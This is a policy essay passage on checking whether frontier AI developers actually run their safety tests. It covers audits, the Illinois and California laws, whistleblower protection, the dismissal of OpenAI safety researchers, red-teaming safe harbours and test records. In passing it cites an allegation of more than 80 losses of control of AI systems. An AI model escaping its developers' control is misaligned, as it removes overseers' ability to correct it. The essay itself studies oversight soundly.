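Outside evaluators already test some models before release, but those tests don't show whether the developer did its own testing properly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose giving auditors much more: the model's internal workings, details of its training, records of how the company allocated computing power, records of its safety decisions, and interviews with staff. The safety records and interviews matter most for finding a skipped test. An auditor could ask evaluators privately which tests they had planned and compare their answers with the system card.

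Companies reasonably worry about theft and leaks. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

To keep auditors independent, they want auditors to disclose financial ties, and people who move between auditing and the industry to wait before starting the new job. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also urge research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A new non-profit body would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, which would partly serve the same purpose as the rechecks in Gujarat.

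The paper describes four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The paper recommends that leading developers soon move to the second, where auditors see more private information and depend less on the company's statements. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. So for now, an audit is more likely to catch carelessness than well-organised deception.

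Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and those organisations could benefit from more demand for audits. But several of the proposals would also restrict auditors, so self-interest is a less convincing explanation for those proposals.

### What Illinois will require

From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor will check whether the developer has followed its own safety framework and published the required reports. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must provide everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, though it can restrict note-taking and copying.

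These terms are better than Gujarat's old system in some ways, but they lack most of what the experiment added:

| | Gujarat's old rules | Gujarat's experiment | Illinois from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | Researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central pool, at a flat rate | The developer, but the fee can't depend on the findings |
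| Who rechecks the work? | Hardly anyone | An independent agency, for a random 20% of readings | The Act provides for no rechecks |

An auditor that wants to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee is fixed. The developer pays the Act's civil penalties for a missing audit or a false statement, so a careless auditor mainly risks its reputation.

The auditor must describe any material breach, assess the developer's internal controls and list its own conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign the report. After receiving it, the developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send the same version to the state. Officials might therefore not see details that would help them decide whether to sue. But the Act exempts any unredacted audit report that officials hold from public-records requests, so its drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some.

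A yearly audit will often come too late to stop a bad launch, but it can still deter one if managers expect the auditor to find the problem and the attorney general to act. However, the auditor measures compliance with the developer's own promises, so a developer with a vague framework could run poor safety tests and still get a clean report. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins. A trial could show a developer which tests it needs to improve, but it could also show which promises to weaken before 2028.

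### Employees

Employees can see things that auditors may miss. An evaluator knows that the team ran out of time, and an engineer may notice that a planned test used no computing power. They may also know whether a manager made an honest mistake or chose to ignore a warning. But they depend on the company for their salaries and often for valuable shares, and a specialist who speaks out may struggle to find another job in a small industry.

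The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added protections for AI whistleblowers to the state's Labor Code. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting that the developer has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report, but doesn't have to be right. Protected reports can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's superiors, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

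Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, according to CalMatters. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue for a court order and recover their legal fees, as Wilson Sonsini explains. Illinois and Connecticut have adopted similar protections, and Connecticut's ban on retaliation took effect in October 2026.

The main weakness of California's AI law is its narrow definition of a covered employee. According to the National Law Review, the definition includes only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An early version of the bill also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. *California's New AI Law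 Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) is also critical, but credits the law with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell employees about their rights.

An engineer who runs the company's computers might discover that a test never took place, but probably wouldn't count as a covered employee. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer for reporting a suspected violation of law to officials or a superior. The gap in protection is widest for conduct that is dangerous but legal, such as running a weak test that the developer's vague framework allows, because only covered employees get special protection for reporting it.

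An internal channel for anonymous reports could make it harder for executives to claim they didn't know about a missing safety test. In Illinois, a large developer will have to share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except anyone a report accuses.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 8 October they published a letter they had sent to the company's safety oversight groups. They feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

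Korbak said that OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing him was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

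OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company called the violations a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what information the three had mishandled.

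The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. A developer needs rules about sensitive information, since a leak could help attackers or competitors, and an employee can break those rules while sincerely trying to improve safety. The researchers' explanation of OpenAI's motive is an inference. But even if OpenAI is right, the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, because people who don't know what the three did can't tell which conversations are safe. OpenAI could reduce this effect by explaining the rule it applied without revealing the sensitive information.

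The case also shows a limit of SB 53, which does not include outside evaluators such as METR among the people to whom employees can make protected reports. An employee who tells an evaluator about a skipped test might therefore have no protection under it, even though the evaluator may understand the problem better than a state official would. A simple improvement would be to protect disclosures to an evaluator or auditor the developer has engaged, provided the employee follows reasonable security rules.

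### Researchers and watchdogs

Outsiders can compare a developer's framework with its system cards and see whether a promised result is missing. The Midas Project found the alleged breaches of SB 53 this way. The method takes few resources and doesn't need the company's permission, but it works only for promises that are specific enough to check. Brundage and colleagues point out that published documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test or show whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

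Researchers can also test the released product. If they easily find a dangerous ability that the system card ruled out, the developer should explain the discrepancy. The finding wouldn't prove that the developer cut corners, because the researchers may have used a method that didn't exist before the launch. Not finding the ability is even weaker evidence about the developer's testing, because the public product usually has safeguards on that can hide it.

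Testers also risk breaking the developer's terms of service, which ban many of the requests that an attacker would make. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Some researchers feared lawsuits, and some chose less sensitive topics to avoid trouble. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), none of the seven major developers examined offered comprehensive protection for independent testing. Companies may have changed their policies since then.

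Longpre and colleagues propose two protections for people who test a developer's models in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a legal safe harbour, the developer would promise not to sue them. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for the testing. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea in March 2024. Computer security offers a precedent, since the US Justice Department's policy is not to prosecute good-faith research in that field.

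An attacker could claim to be a researcher. To address this, Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits could vet people before they start, or that developers could offer a proper appeal after a suspension. Vetting protects better against attackers, particularly for biology and hacking, but it favours well-connected researchers. An appeal lets more people test, though a suspended researcher may lose weeks of work while waiting for a decision.

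### Reduced penalties for self-reporting

A developer usually learns about its own mistakes before anyone else does. A regulator can encourage it to disclose them promptly by reducing the penalty if it does. SB 53 and the Illinois law contain no such reduction, but both tie the fine to the severity of the violation, so a court might be lenient towards a company that came forward.

Since the 1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency has offered reduced fines to companies that report their own violations. To qualify under its Audit Policy, a company generally has to report a violation within 21 days of discovering it and correct it within 60. If the company found the violation through a systematic audit, the agency waives the punitive part of the fine. Otherwise it can reduce that part by 75%. It can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. The reduction isn't available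 for repeated violations, for those that caused serious harm, or where the government would have found the problem anyway.

Research on this policy is mixed. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found in 2004 that the violations companies reported were mostly minor compared with those the agency discovered itself. In 2008, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement. Short and Toffel later found that facilities that reported violations went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. But well-managed companies may be more willing to report violations, so the policy may not have caused all of that improvement.

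A discount for self-reporting can also leave a developer better off for having cut corners. Suppose a developer launches seven days early by skipping a test, reports itself two weeks later, and receives a six-day halt instead of the usual 18. It has still gained a day. To prevent this, the regulator should halt the model for at least the seven days gained and waive no more than the other 11.

Even then, the developer may stay silent. It loses seven days if it confesses and 18 if it is caught, so silence loses it less time on average whenever the chance of detection is below 39%. Self-reporting therefore works best when auditors or employees are already likely to expose the problem. Without that pressure, disclosure may be incomplete. California, for example, alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of more than 80 losses of control.

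A developer that reports a missed test before launch has gained nothing yet, so the regulator could waive the whole penalty once the developer runs the test. After launch, the regulator should offer a smaller reduction, and none once an employee or auditor has reported the same violation. This would give managers a reason to act quickly on an internal warning.

### Records for reconstructing a test

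An auditor who arrives months later needs records that show what the developer did at the time. Neither SB 53 nor the Illinois law lists the test records a developer must create, though both require it to keep the unredacted versions of published documents for five years. Five kinds of record would expose most of the shortcuts that a developer might take:

| Record | Shortcut it could expose |
|---|---|
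| The exact model version and the safeguards switched on | Testing one version and releasing another |
| A test plan, with the pass mark, dated before the first run | Dropping a test or moving the threshold after seeing the score |
| Staff hours, computing time and number of attempts per task | Weak elicitation |
| Every run, including failed and abandoned ones | Reporting only the most reassuring results |
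| Who approved the release, when, what results they had and who objected | Launching before the results were in, or blaming a subordinate later |

The developer could write some of these records after the event, so their dates need independent proof. Before testing starts, the developer could send an outside body a cryptographic hash of the model and the test plan. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The outside body would learn nothing about the contents, but an auditor could later check whether the developer had changed them.

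A dishonest developer might also leave out runs with bad results. Auditors could compare the test records with the logs of the computers that ran the model, which a different team usually keeps. If the system card lists 200 attempts and the logs contain 350, auditors can ask about the other 150. Those runs might have crashed, or the developer might have repeated the test until it got a low score.

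Full transcripts may contain dangerous instructions, so the developer should store them securely and let auditors read them on its premises. Keeping them should cost little compared with training a frontier model. Managers may still prefer to have no written evidence of a shortcut, but a regulator can require developers to keep records and treat a test without adequate records as if it was never run.
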